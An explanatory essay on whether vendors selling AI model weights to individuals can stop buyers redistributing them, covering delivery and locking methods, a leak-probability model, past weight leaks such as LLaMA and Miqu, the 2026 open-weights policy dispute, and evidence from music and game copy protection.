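# Selling AI model weights to individuals: can law, skill, price, exclusivity or technical locks stop buyers passing them on?

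## What it means to sell a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine the model's output for a given input. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, may have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who has the weights, suitable hardware and software to run them can use the model without the involvement or knowledge of the company that trained it.

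Companies that train models let other people use them in two established ways. Under paid access, the weights stay on the company's own machines, and customers send prompts and get answers through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). Under open release, the company posts the weights of what is then called an open-weight model for anyone to download, usually under a licence. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, warns companies not to confuse open-weight models with open-source software, because many open-weight licences carry custom terms on commercial use and redistribution.

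A sale of weights lies between the two. The buyer pays, receives a copy and runs it on their own hardware, and the vendor hopes that nobody else gets that copy without paying. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, described a similar middle ground in a 2024 report, in which a developer can give weights to vetted researchers, rather than to paying buyers, and withhold them from the public.

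Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. The technology newsletter Interconnected reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a 1.56-terabyte download. That is enormous for home computing, but it fits on a two-terabyte portable drive and can be transferred over a gigabit internet line in about three and a half hours. A buyer can therefore give someone else a complete copy and still have their own. Redistribution here means a buyer passing the weights to anyone the vendor did not sell them to.

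### Why anyone would want such a sale

Privacy is the clearest reason to buy a model's weights. A customer of an online service sends every prompt to the provider, whereas a company that runs its own copy can keep prompts and data entirely inside its own systems. Cooley counts this as a main advantage of open-weight models, and NTIA names healthcare and finance as fields where it matters. Households have similar concerns. In *Open Weight Durability* (2026), the AI researcher James Betker looks forward to hosting a private assistant on a small computer cluster in the basement, and finds the idea of a home robot that answers to an outside company far worse than a chatbot that does.

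The other reason is control. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, rather than something a company lends on its own terms and can restrict. That access can end abruptly. In June 2026 a US export-control order restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality. The Next Web reported that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not practically enforce the rule across a shared cloud service. A copy on a customer's own machine would have kept running.

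All this is already available free to anyone content with an open-weight model. A vendor can charge only if its model offers something the free ones lack, or if free models stop being released. Betker thinks the releases could stop. Large models are extremely expensive to train, and Betker "can all but guarantee" that no company now making open releases recovers its costs from them. Betker attributes the releases to overinvestment in AI, the need for companies behind OpenAI and Anthropic to find another way to compete, the prestige of openness, and lax regulation. A laboratory that took the lead would probably stop. Betker offers no financial accounts to support the claim about costs, but the Chinese business site Huxiu gives a similar picture in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them free"), in which makers earn money from API fees, private deployments,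 services to businesses and their own products, but nothing from the weights themselves.

Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, describes licences that claim a share of the revenue of businesses building on a model, and calls them experiments in keeping near-frontier open models affordable to build. Moonshot is asking for as much as 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from Kimi K3 on their clouds, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026), which cites Reuters. Betker places more hope in chip makers such as Nvidia, which can give models away because models help sell chips. Selling copies to individuals would be another way to fund models, though Betker does not propose it. Sellers would have to overcome the problem of buyers passing copies on, whereas Nvidia loses nothing when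 people copy its models.

### How the vendor hands the model over

The simplest way to deliver the weights is as a plain file. The buyer can then inspect them, copy them, fine-tune them (train them further on new data) and quantise them (store them with fewer bits each, so that the model fits on smaller hardware at some loss of quality), just as a user of an open-weight model can. Only the contract and the buyer's own scruples deter the buyer from passing the weights on.

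Alternatively, the vendor can deliver an encrypted file that only one device can open. The usual design relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor built so that the machine's owner cannot read what runs inside it. Before the vendor releases the decryption key, a remote attestation checks over a network that the machine is running the approved hardware and software. A friend who receives a copy of the encrypted file cannot use it. However, the weights must exist in usable form inside the buyer's machine whenever the model runs, so the protection depends on that processor's security. If the device breaks, the buyer needs a new key from the vendor, which restores part of the dependence they bought the weights to avoid.

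The vendor can also keep the file out of the buyer's hands by installing the weights in a sealed machine on the buyer's premises. The buyer types in prompts and reads the answers. Prompts never leave the building, provided the machine has no hidden connection to the vendor, and copying the weights requires attacking the machine itself. However, every customer needs the vendor's hardware and can fine-tune or inspect the model only as far as the vendor allows. A buyer who wants only privacy gives up little, but for one who wants the model as property in Alexander's sense, the arrangement is closer to renting an appliance.

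### Who passes weights on, and why

Sharing among a few friends is the mildest kind of redistribution. One person lends a copy out of generosity, or five people split the price to save money. The number of copies stays small, and the vendor may never find out.

A public leak puts a copy where anyone can download it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. Some people leak models for status, and others because they believe models should be free. Some do it by accident, by uploading the wrong folder or leaving a server open. A thief can also steal the weights from a buyer who meant no harm, and then leak them. Cooley points out that a company running its own copy becomes responsible for securing it. Households that buy weights take on the same work without security staff.

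A buyer who wants to profit from the weights can sell them to a host or become one. A host is a business that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. A buyer who becomes a host doesn't pass on the file, but the vendor still loses customers, because one copy on a large enough cluster can serve thousands of people who would otherwise have bought their own.

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 suggests that makers worry most about companies that host a model and sell access to it. The licence lets anyone copy, modify and sell the weights. But a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. This threshold counts all revenue, not just revenue from Kimi. Huxiu notes that a start-up earning $19 million, all from selling model access, is therefore exempt,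 while a cloud giant that has just begun to offer K3 is covered at once. According to Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models is above the threshold. Moonshot thus gives up all control over copying between friends and public downloads, but still tries to control the hosts, which are few, visible and have money.

The motives also affect what a vendor can do. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a host with assets to lose, but it has no effect on a buyer who does not know the weights have been stolen.

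### The chance that at least one buyer leaks

Suppose a vendor has sold to *n* buyers, and each of them, independently of the others, has probability *q* of causing a public leak within a year. One buyer gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

The values of *q* below are illustrations, not measurements. The last column assumes that each buyer runs the same risk afresh every year.

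| Buyers (*n*) | Chance per buyer per year (*q*) | Expected leaks per year (*nq*) | At least one leak within a year | At least one within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | about 18% | about 63% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 | about 92% | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 | about 10% | about 39% |

When *q* is small, the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on the product *nq*, so a vendor who sells to a thousand times as many buyers must make each one a thousand times less likely to leak to keep the risk the same. The customers in the third row are very trustworthy, with only one in ten thousand leaking in a year, but a leak is still practically certain. To hold the yearly risk at 10% with 100,000 buyers, the vendor needs (1 − *q*)^100,000 = 0.9, which gives a *q* of about one in a million. With 20 buyers, a *q* of one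 in 190 is enough.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that buyers leak independently and at the same rate. They may all use the same locking software, for instance, and a flaw in it would expose all of them at about the same time. Shared risk makes the chance of at least one leak smaller than the formula gives. Consider the 500 buyers again, but with even odds that the lock is sound, in which case nobody leaks, or flawed, in which case each buyer leaks with probability 1%. The average *q* is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 92% to about 50%.

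Differences between buyers have the opposite effect, making the formula understate the chance of a leak. If 99,999 customers would never leak the model and one bought it in order to publish it, the average *q* is one in 100,000. The formula then gives 63%, but the true chance is 100%. This second error seems more serious for a sale open to anyone with the money, because a vendor can interview 20 buyers but not 100,000, and the people most eager to publish a model have good reason to buy it.

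### Lost sales and dangerous models

How serious a leak is depends on the kind of harm it causes. One kind is lost sales, and a vendor can survive losing some. Not everyone who takes a free copy would have paid for one, and some customers will keep paying for updates or support, or because they think it right to pay. Lambert calls weights "very transient on average", although many companies still run workflows on Meta's old Llama 3, so a leak in a model's third year generally costs the vendor less than one in its first month. According to the so-called darknet argument, a single publicly leaked copy is enough to supply everybody, but even then the vendor can sell the next model.

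The spread of a model that may be dangerous is different because nobody can undo it. NTIA notes that a website can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, then distribute the altered version. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight advanced AI, starts from both facts and proposes that developers earn the right to more open release through risk assessment.

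The developer therefore loses control once the first copy leaves, and it must keep anything it doesn't want to circulate out of the model from the start. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company removed cybersecurity data from the training. The released version solved 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for the unrestricted version, a fairly modest reduction.

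The danger a leak adds depends on what is already available. NTIA calls this marginal risk, meaning the additional risk that available weights bring compared with closed models and older technology. A leaked model no better than the free ones adds little danger, but a general-purpose model no better than the free ones is also hard to sell. In August 2026 Alexander put the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones at about six months. That lead is most of what a vendor of a general model would have to offer, and any new danger would come from it too. A narrower product, such as a model tuned to imitate voices for audiobooks or read old handwriting, may avoid this problem, since its advantage need not be useful to a terrorist.

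The two harms also fall on different people. Lost sales hurt the vendor, who can account for them when setting the price. Misuse of the model hurts people who took no part in the sale, and a price that makes up for copying doesn't help them.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Anyone selling weights today does so during a political argument about giving them away. On 22 July 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that both stood to gain from greater scrutiny of those models. Two days later, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations have signed. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which Axios said in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) left Anthropic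 alone.

The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single provider. They also argue that defenders against AI-assisted attacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and considers government restriction the greater risk at present.

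Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He disputes the assumption that broad access favours defenders, because in biology a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to organise. He wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

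Some critics want governments to go beyond testing models and ban those that fail safety assessments. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that such a ban would work better than sceptics think, because people get weights from platforms and run them on clouds that the law can reach. A separate dispute concerns China, whose laboratories make the best open models. Yeni Şafak reported that in November two Republican committee chairmen in the US House urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure.

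Alexander takes a third position, which is to wait, arguing that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and that the first serious AI-assisted attack will lead to a ban long before attacks become catastrophic. Alexander concedes that progress may be too fast for such a warning. Even if the warning comes, a ban can stop new releases and shut down hosts, but it cannot recover the copies already on people's drives.

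The two camps agree that releasing weights is irreversible. The letter's signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace, and Amodei makes the same point. They disagree about how dangerous the models are and whom they help most. Amodei's proposed test would also apply to sold weights, since it covers all sufficiently capable models however they reach their users. For a dangerous model that seems right even when there are few buyers. If each of 20 buyers has a 1% chance of leaking the weights each year, at least one leak within five years is more likely than not.

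## What happened to weights given to selected people

Several companies have given a model's weights to selected people and tried to keep them from everyone else. None was selling to households, and some charged nothing, but these cases are the closest available evidence of what would happen if a vendor sold weights to individuals. Meta's LLaMA has the most complete public record.

### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

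On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four language models ranging from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. People applied for the weights through an online form, and Meta decided case by case among academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. Successful applicants paid nothing and accepted a licence for non-commercial research. Meta said these limits were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

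The restriction held for about a week. Around 3 March, a user named "llamanon" posted a torrent (a BitTorrent download link) for the smallest and largest models on the anonymous message board 4chan. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that someone then proposed listing the torrent on Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to save bandwidth. Copies also came from another source. In a transcript of an interview with The Verge on 6 March, the developer shawwn describes downloading the models from Facebook, not 4chan.

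People had LLaMA running at home within days, although even the smallest version at first needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than almost any home computer had. Analytics India Magazine recounts that over the first weekend hobbyists got it working on a single mid-range gaming card by quantising it. One researcher ran the smallest version on an ordinary desktop processor at several words a second, and 4chan users wrote a step-by-step guide. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running such models on everyday machines, which many local AI tools still use.

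On 6 March, Meta sent a takedown notice asking Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to remove copies. Two weeks later it sent GitHub a notice about a script that downloaded the weights from a mirror. Both companies complied, but no company could shut down the torrent. Meta's spokesperson told VICE that some people had tried to get around the approval process and that the release strategy still struck the right balance. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would keep its open research practices. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, which Meta could have used to trace the copy, but Meta has not publicly named anyone.

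Meta lost no sales from the leak, because it was not selling LLaMA, but it lost control over who used the model. The people who respected the licence arguably lost more. The commentary *Runaway LLaMA* points to Stanford researchers who built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and held back its weights while they talked to Meta. Meanwhile, anyone willing to ignore the licence could use the original however they liked. In July 2023 Meta offered the next generation, Llama 2, for download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The leak may have hastened that decision, but Meta already favoured openness, and the effect of the leak can't be separated from that preference.

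### Mistral's "Miqu", 2024

The Mistral leak more closely resembles a sale because the weights went to customers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers, so it retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had the use of its whole computing cluster. It finished the main training in September 2023, on the day it released its first public model. Customers received a quantised copy with a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leak. Neither Mistral nor its customers have published the contracts.

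About four months later, around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. According to VentureBeat, a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Hugging Face page recommended the prompt format that Mistral's models use, and people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Some suspected Mistral of leaking the model as a publicity stunt. Within days, Mensch wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model.

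By then the model was popular. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early tests by users it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had released openly. In some tests it beat Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model, and in one it came second only to OpenAI's GPT-4. Users also converted the files back to a higher-precision format, which makes further training easier. The conversion cannot restore the detail that quantisation removed, so Mistral still had a better copy than anyone else, but the copy it had given customers was good enough to cause the excitement.

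Mensch proposed an edit titled "Might consider attribution" to the model's Hugging Face page, rather than asking Hugging Face to take the model down. Most commenters were delighted. Users thanked Mistral for being so relaxed, asked for the full-precision weights, and suggested a licence called "apache-2.0-but-leaked", a play on the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. One reported running the model on a rented server that cost $30 a month. A few objected. One commenter, who said they were quite angry, called the model stolen and told the others that demands like theirs were why people stop contributing to open-source projects.

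Mistral has not put a figure on its losses from the leak. The leaked model rivalled one that Mistral charged for, so some sales must have been at risk, but Mensch could point to better models on the way. A company with only that one set of weights to sell would have found it harder to respond with good humour. His response was probably also sound business, because a takedown would not have recovered the copies and would have annoyed the developers whose goodwill had built Mistral's reputation.

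### NovelAI's image model, 2022

Anlatan, the American firm behind NovelAI, sold subscriptions to an online service for writing stories and, from 3 October 2022, for generating pictures from typed descriptions. It had built its image model by training Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, on a large collection of anime-style illustrations. Nobody outside the company was supposed to receive the model's weights.

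Intruders broke in three days after the launch and took source code as well as the model. They got in through NovelAI's GitHub and secondary repositories, according to *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出* ("Trained model leaked through unauthorised access to NovelAI's GitHub and secondary repositories on 6 October 2022"), by the anonymous user stopleakedmodel (2023).

The model then spread through merging, which hobbyists use to make new image models from old ones. Neither LLaMA nor Miqu had needed this to spread. Two models trained from the same parent have the same number of weights in the same positions, so a program can average each pair. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in the other, an equal mix has 0.25 there. The merged model's images have some of the character of both. NovelAI's model and the hobbyists' own all descended from Stable Diffusion, so they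 could be merged directly. Another anonymous user complained on Hugging Face that two popular merges, AbyssOrangeMix2 and Anything v4.0, contained the stolen model. Both complaints come from accounts with names chosen for the campaign, and neither proves the ancestry of a particular file. Still, hobbyists treated the leak as common knowledge. A guide to NovelAI's later model, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, has a section on how it differs from "the NAI leak" and another on whether it will leak too.

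Merging makes a takedown much harder. A notice against the original file does not remove a merged model under another name, and people who download the merged model may not know where part of it came from. According to the complaint on Hugging Face, Anlatan asserts its copyright and forbids commercial use, but hobbyists were still using the merges months after the theft.

Anlatan kept selling subscriptions. In March 2023 Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave announced it as one of the first customers for Nvidia's newest chips, and it later released better image models. Anlatan may have lost some subscribers to the stolen copy and gained others from the attention, but it has published nothing that would separate the two effects.

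Anlatan's weights were stolen from its own repositories, the only set it had to defend. A vendor with 500 customers depends on all of them to protect their copies, and most of them care less about the model than Anlatan did.

### The model inside Chrome

Google puts a small language model, Gemini Nano, on the computers of people who use its Chrome browser. It does not select the recipients or sell the model separately. The model drew wide attention in May 2026, when users discovered a file of several gigabytes that they had not asked for. In Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Google confirmed that the file was Gemini Nano, said Chrome had offered the model since 2024 for features such as scam detection, and pointed to a setting for removing it. Users complained about disk space, and hardly anyone seems to have worried that they could copy the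 file.

A user had already copied Gemini Nano's weights out of a test version of Chrome and posted them on Hugging Face under the title *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. This was easier than "extracted" suggests. The page gives the folder where Chrome keeps the file, weights.bin, and includes a short web page for running it with Google's own free software. The poster disclaimed ownership and linked to Google's usage policy. Hugging Face has at least one more copy of the page. Microlink, which sells browser automation tools, explains to customers how to pack up the model files and run them on another machine.

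Google probably lost very little, because it gives the model to anyone who installs Chrome, and a model small enough to run unnoticed on a laptop has limited value to a competitor. But the episode suggests that once millions of people have a plain file, one curious tester is enough to leak it, and that tester need not be dishonest or even a customer. Updates don't prevent this. According to Chrome for Developers' *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, Google sends each new version as a complete file, because the weights can differ so much between versions. Anyone can therefore copy the latest Gemini Nano after each update.

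### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

No paying customer is publicly known to have leaked the weights of a large commercial model in 2025 or 2026. The leaks that made the news in those years exposed something other than model weights.

In 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI accidentally published a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private models, some of them apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that a security firm warned the employee on 2 March and found the key still working on 30 April. xAI could end the exposure by cancelling the key, but nobody can cancel a copy of the weights.

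In April 2026 outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies to let them strengthen their security before a wider release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The security executive David Lindner told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A vendor who counts contracts in the formula for the chance of a leak will therefore usually count too few people. With invented figures, 40 companies with a 1% risk each have about a 33% chance of at least one leak, but if 4,000 people inside those companies each carry a risk of only 0.1%, the chance is about 98%.

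That spring, Anthropic also exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The package did not include the model's weights.

The incident closest to a leak of weights happened at Fireworks AI, a host with more than 10,000 customers. Intruders used the company's internal credentials in early October 2026, and on 24 October they got into its development machines through a breach at an outside cloud provider. Fireworks at first found no sign that they had touched customers' models or datasets, but it disclosed more in November. *警惕AI資安風險* ("Beware of AI security risks"; 林, 2026) lists some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights among what the intruders reached. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several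 weeks*, citing Bloomberg, describes partially created models and tens of thousands of files. The customers had not leaked anything themselves but had trusted a host, as a buyer without enough hardware might do with weights it had paid for.

No customer is known to have leaked a large model in these two years, but how reassuring that is depends on how many customers had one. The few leading companies that install models on customers' machines rarely say how many they have installed. If 20 customers had each held a model for a year, and each had a 14% chance of leaking it, there would still be about a 5% chance of no leaks (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). So 20 customer-years without a leak can't rule out a risk of 14% per buyer per year. A vendor with 100,000 buyers needs that risk to be about one in a million. Supporting that figure with the same confidence would take roughly three million leak-free buyer-years,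 or 30 years with 100,000 buyers.

The absence of public leaks is also weak evidence against secret theft, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to hide it. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level a company can withstand ordinary attacks but is still vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

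### Two recipients that kept the weights in

In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, with 175 billion weights. OpenAI continued to sell access to GPT-3 through its API, but only Microsoft could have the model itself to use in its own products. More than six years later there is no known leak of the weights.

Microsoft had strong reasons to protect GPT-3's weights. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and a leak would have destroyed the exclusivity it had just obtained. It also had a large security staff. The licence may not even have put the weights anywhere new, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft supplied. GPT-3 also soon became less worth stealing. In 2023 Meta reported that its 13-billion-weight LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests, and after LLaMA leaked, anyone could get it. By 2024,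 there were free models that were newer, smaller and better than GPT-3.

OpenAI went further in 2025, when it installed its o3 reasoning model at a US national laboratory that wanted to run it on its own supercomputer, cut off from the internet. According to Replicated, which sells tools for installing software on customers' premises, engineers carried the weights by hand into a building where phones and other electronics are forbidden, then connected the model to the laboratory's network. Replicated expects large companies to demand the same, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. No leak of o3's weights is known.

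The laboratory already had these precautions to protect government secrets, so OpenAI didn't have to persuade anyone to adopt them. Its staff already accept searches and vetting, and could lose their careers for smuggling out a drive. These conditions would be hard to reproduce in a family home, or even in a medium-sized firm. Both cases suggest that a single recipient can guard weights for years when it has its own reasons to do so and the means.

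### What the cases have in common

The person who leaked the weights was generally not the person who had agreed to keep them private. Mistral supplied its model to a company, and one of that company's employees leaked it. The intruders who took NovelAI's weights had no agreement with the company. Whoever posted LLaMA may have been an approved researcher, or may have got a copy from one. A vendor can choose its customers well and still know nothing about the people who will have the file on their machines.

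The leaked models were also better, at least for a while, than any free model of the same kind, and many hobbyists wanted them. The public had little comparable to LLaMA when it came out, NovelAI's model drew anime pictures unusually well, and Miqu was close to GPT-4 on some tests. Hobbyists did much of the later work of shrinking the models, writing guides and merging weights, and none of the owners regained control of its model.

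All four companies survived, but their income came from elsewhere. Meta sells advertising, Google gives Gemini Nano away with its browser, and NovelAI and Mistral charged for online services that a leaked file only partly replaced. A firm that depends on selling copies would be more exposed. These cases don't show how much such a firm would lose, or whether a buyer who had paid $500 or $5,000 for a copy would have been more careful with it.

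These cases can't be used to calculate a leak rate either. Mensch spoke of "a few selected customers". If there were ten, one leak would be a 10% rate, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Even that range treats the evidence as better than it is, since Miqu is on record only because it leaked. Companies that quietly gave a model to a handful of customers and had no trouble had no reason to announce it. Private sharing is also missing from the record, because a customer who gives a copy to two friends leaves nothing for a journalist to find.

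The harm from these leaks is also a poor guide to the harm the next one could do. LLaMA and Miqu were 2023 language models, much weaker than the systems now on sale, and NovelAI's model generated images. The leaks caused no known catastrophe. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what it could do to other people's software, and no model like that is yet known to have leaked.

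## What copy protection did for music, games, books and film

LLaMA and Miqu both leaked, but those cases don't show how much a seller loses to copying. Publishers of music, games, books and films have far more experience with such losses. They have tried locks, lawsuits, takedown notices and new laws, and economists have measured how several of these affected sales.

### How a lock on a song or film works

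DRM starts with encryption. The publisher scrambles a film so that it can't be played without a secret key, which is a long number. When a customer pays, the vendor sends a licence containing the key and rules, such as a limit of three devices. An approved player checks the rules, unscrambles the film in its own memory and shows it, while hiding the key and the unscrambled file from the customer.

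*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues, lists what a copy protection system has to prevent. The customer must not be able to strip the encryption from a film and send it to a friend, clone the player onto another machine, disobey the rules attached to the film, or remove those rules.

DRM is hard to secure because the customer owns the device that decrypts the work. Encryption normally protects a message from a third party, such as an eavesdropper trying to read the card number a shopper sends to a website. With DRM, the recipient is also the person the publisher wants to keep out. That person has both the scrambled film and the key on a machine at home, and unlimited time to find where the player hides the key.

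Biddle and colleagues therefore assumed that somebody would break any system, and asked how far the break would spread. They called a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks if a method that broke it on one player would work on all of them. The lock on DVDs was weak in this way. Programmers worked out how to remove it, and their code spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. Even so, DVDs sold far better than the film industry had expected.

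Media files also have a weakness that model weights don't. A film has to be shown to the viewer, so anyone can record it as it plays. In 2002, a video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to copy television programmes. A model's users only need to receive its answers, and a rival who records enough of those can train an imitation but does not obtain the weights.

### Why one unlocked copy can be enough

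Even a lock that stops almost everybody may protect very little. Biddle and colleagues based this argument on three assumptions:

1. Some of the people who receive a widely sold work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people.

They called the resulting network the darknet, by which they meant every means of passing copies around, including discs handed to friends. The word now usually means hidden parts of the internet.

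The first unlocked copy may come from a skilled customer who removes the lock, or from someone who gets the work before the publisher locks it. Nobody who receives that copy needs any skill. If everyone with a copy gave it to two new people every day, the number of holders would triple daily, and one copy would become more than a million within 13 days. A harder lock reduces the number of customers who can release the first copy, but when there are many buyers, a few who can are usually enough.

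The argument depends on copies spreading freely, and Biddle and colleagues considered whether the law could prevent that. Napster, the first popular service for swapping songs, kept its index on its own servers, and users left when courts made it block copyrighted titles. A later network, Gnutella, had no central index, but a small fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could identify those users. If lawsuits closed every public network, people would still copy within circles of friends, relatives and colleagues. These circles overlap, so a few enthusiasts could carry popular works from one to the next. If the circles were isolated, though, even a weak lock would work very well, because each unlocked copy would reach only a handful of people.

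The darknet argument covers works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers. Biddle and colleagues set aside military, industrial and personal secrets because few people hold them. A model sold to 20 companies is closer to an industrial secret than to a hit song, so the argument applies to it less well than to a model on general sale.

They also concluded that a vendor would probably earn more by selling unlocked files and competing on convenience and low cost. Free copies compete with the product, and a locked song is worth less to its buyer than a free copy because the buyer can do less with it.

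### Where locks paid and where they cost money

The record industry tested that prediction a few years later. The four big companies, EMI, Sony, Universal and Warner, at first sold downloads with locks. A song from Apple's iTunes store would play on any iPod in the household but was hard to move between computers. In April 2007 EMI unexpectedly dropped the locks from its whole catalogue. The other three did not fully follow until April 2009.

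Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used the two-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing monthly sales of EMI's albums with those of similar albums from the other companies before and after EMI's decision. The data covered 5,864 albums by 634 artists. Digital sales of EMI's albums rose by about 10% relative to the rest.

Sales of the less popular albums rose about 30%, while sales of the best-sellers did not rise. Zhang attributes this to people discovering little-known music through friends, which locks make harder. To test this, Zhang looked at artists who had recorded for both EMI and another company. After EMI dropped its locks, those artists' less popular albums from the other company also sold more, although that company had not changed how it sold them.

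The 10% is an average that weights every album equally, however many copies it sells. Albums that had sold fewer than 50,000 copies in their first three years made up nearly half of the sample but only 2% of total sales, so a large rise among such albums adds little money. However, Barney Wragg, who ran EMI's digital operations at the time, told Zhang that the company's total digital sales had risen by about 10%.

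EMI gave up very little protection by removing the locks from its downloads, because the same songs were on CDs that anyone could copy to a computer. The locks therefore could not delay the first free copy, but they inconvenienced paying customers. Songs from one shop would not play on another company's device, and they could become unusable if the shop closed. Some customers may have turned to pirated copies to avoid the trouble.

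PC games are different because people usually cannot buy an unlocked version. Many publishers use Denuvo, a commercial protection system. William Volckmann, of the Institute for Private Capital in the US, studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), Volckmann estimated that a game earns about 20% less in total if crackers break the protection in its first week. The estimated loss is 5% if they take six weeks and close to zero if they take twelve.

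These three figures fit a loss that halves with every three weeks a game goes uncracked. It would be 20% for a crack at release, 10% after three weeks, 5% after six and a little over 1% after twelve. This would happen if a game's sales fall at about that rate and piracy takes a fifth of the remaining sales. On a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, protection that holds for six weeks saves about $7.5 million compared with a crack at release. Another six weeks saves at most $2.5 million more.

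Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. After that, they could remove it "with minimal losses" and perhaps win over customers who strongly dislike DRM. Heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* quotes this phrase from the study. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* mentions repeated complaints that protection makes new games run worse, and Volckmann acknowledged that players are sensitive to such side effects.

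The size of the loss is less certain than the pattern. Volckmann had no sales figures and used Steam reviews and player counts instead, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. Crackers also choose their targets, so the games they broke first may have differed from the others in ways that affect sales. The sample ends in 2022, and the value of protection to a publisher in 2026 depends on how fast crackers now work.

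The evidence from music and games suggests that a lock earns money only if it delays the first free copy while the work is selling fast. Music locks put customers off without delaying copies. Game locks held off free copies during the weeks of fast sales, and the gain apparently outweighed the annoyance to customers.

A lock on weights may not hold as long as Denuvo does on games. A game is a program, so its maker can build in checks that crackers have to find and disable. Weights are more like a song, which is passive data that any player can read once someone has unscrambled it. Biddle and colleagues thought programs were easier to protect than songs, although crackers had by then broken every system for protecting programs too.

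### Warnings, takedowns and shutdowns

Instead of locking files, publishers can act against the people who share copies or the sites that distribute them. France's HADOPI law of 2009 provided for two warnings to internet users who shared copyrighted files. After a third offence within a year, a judge could suspend their internet account for up to a month.

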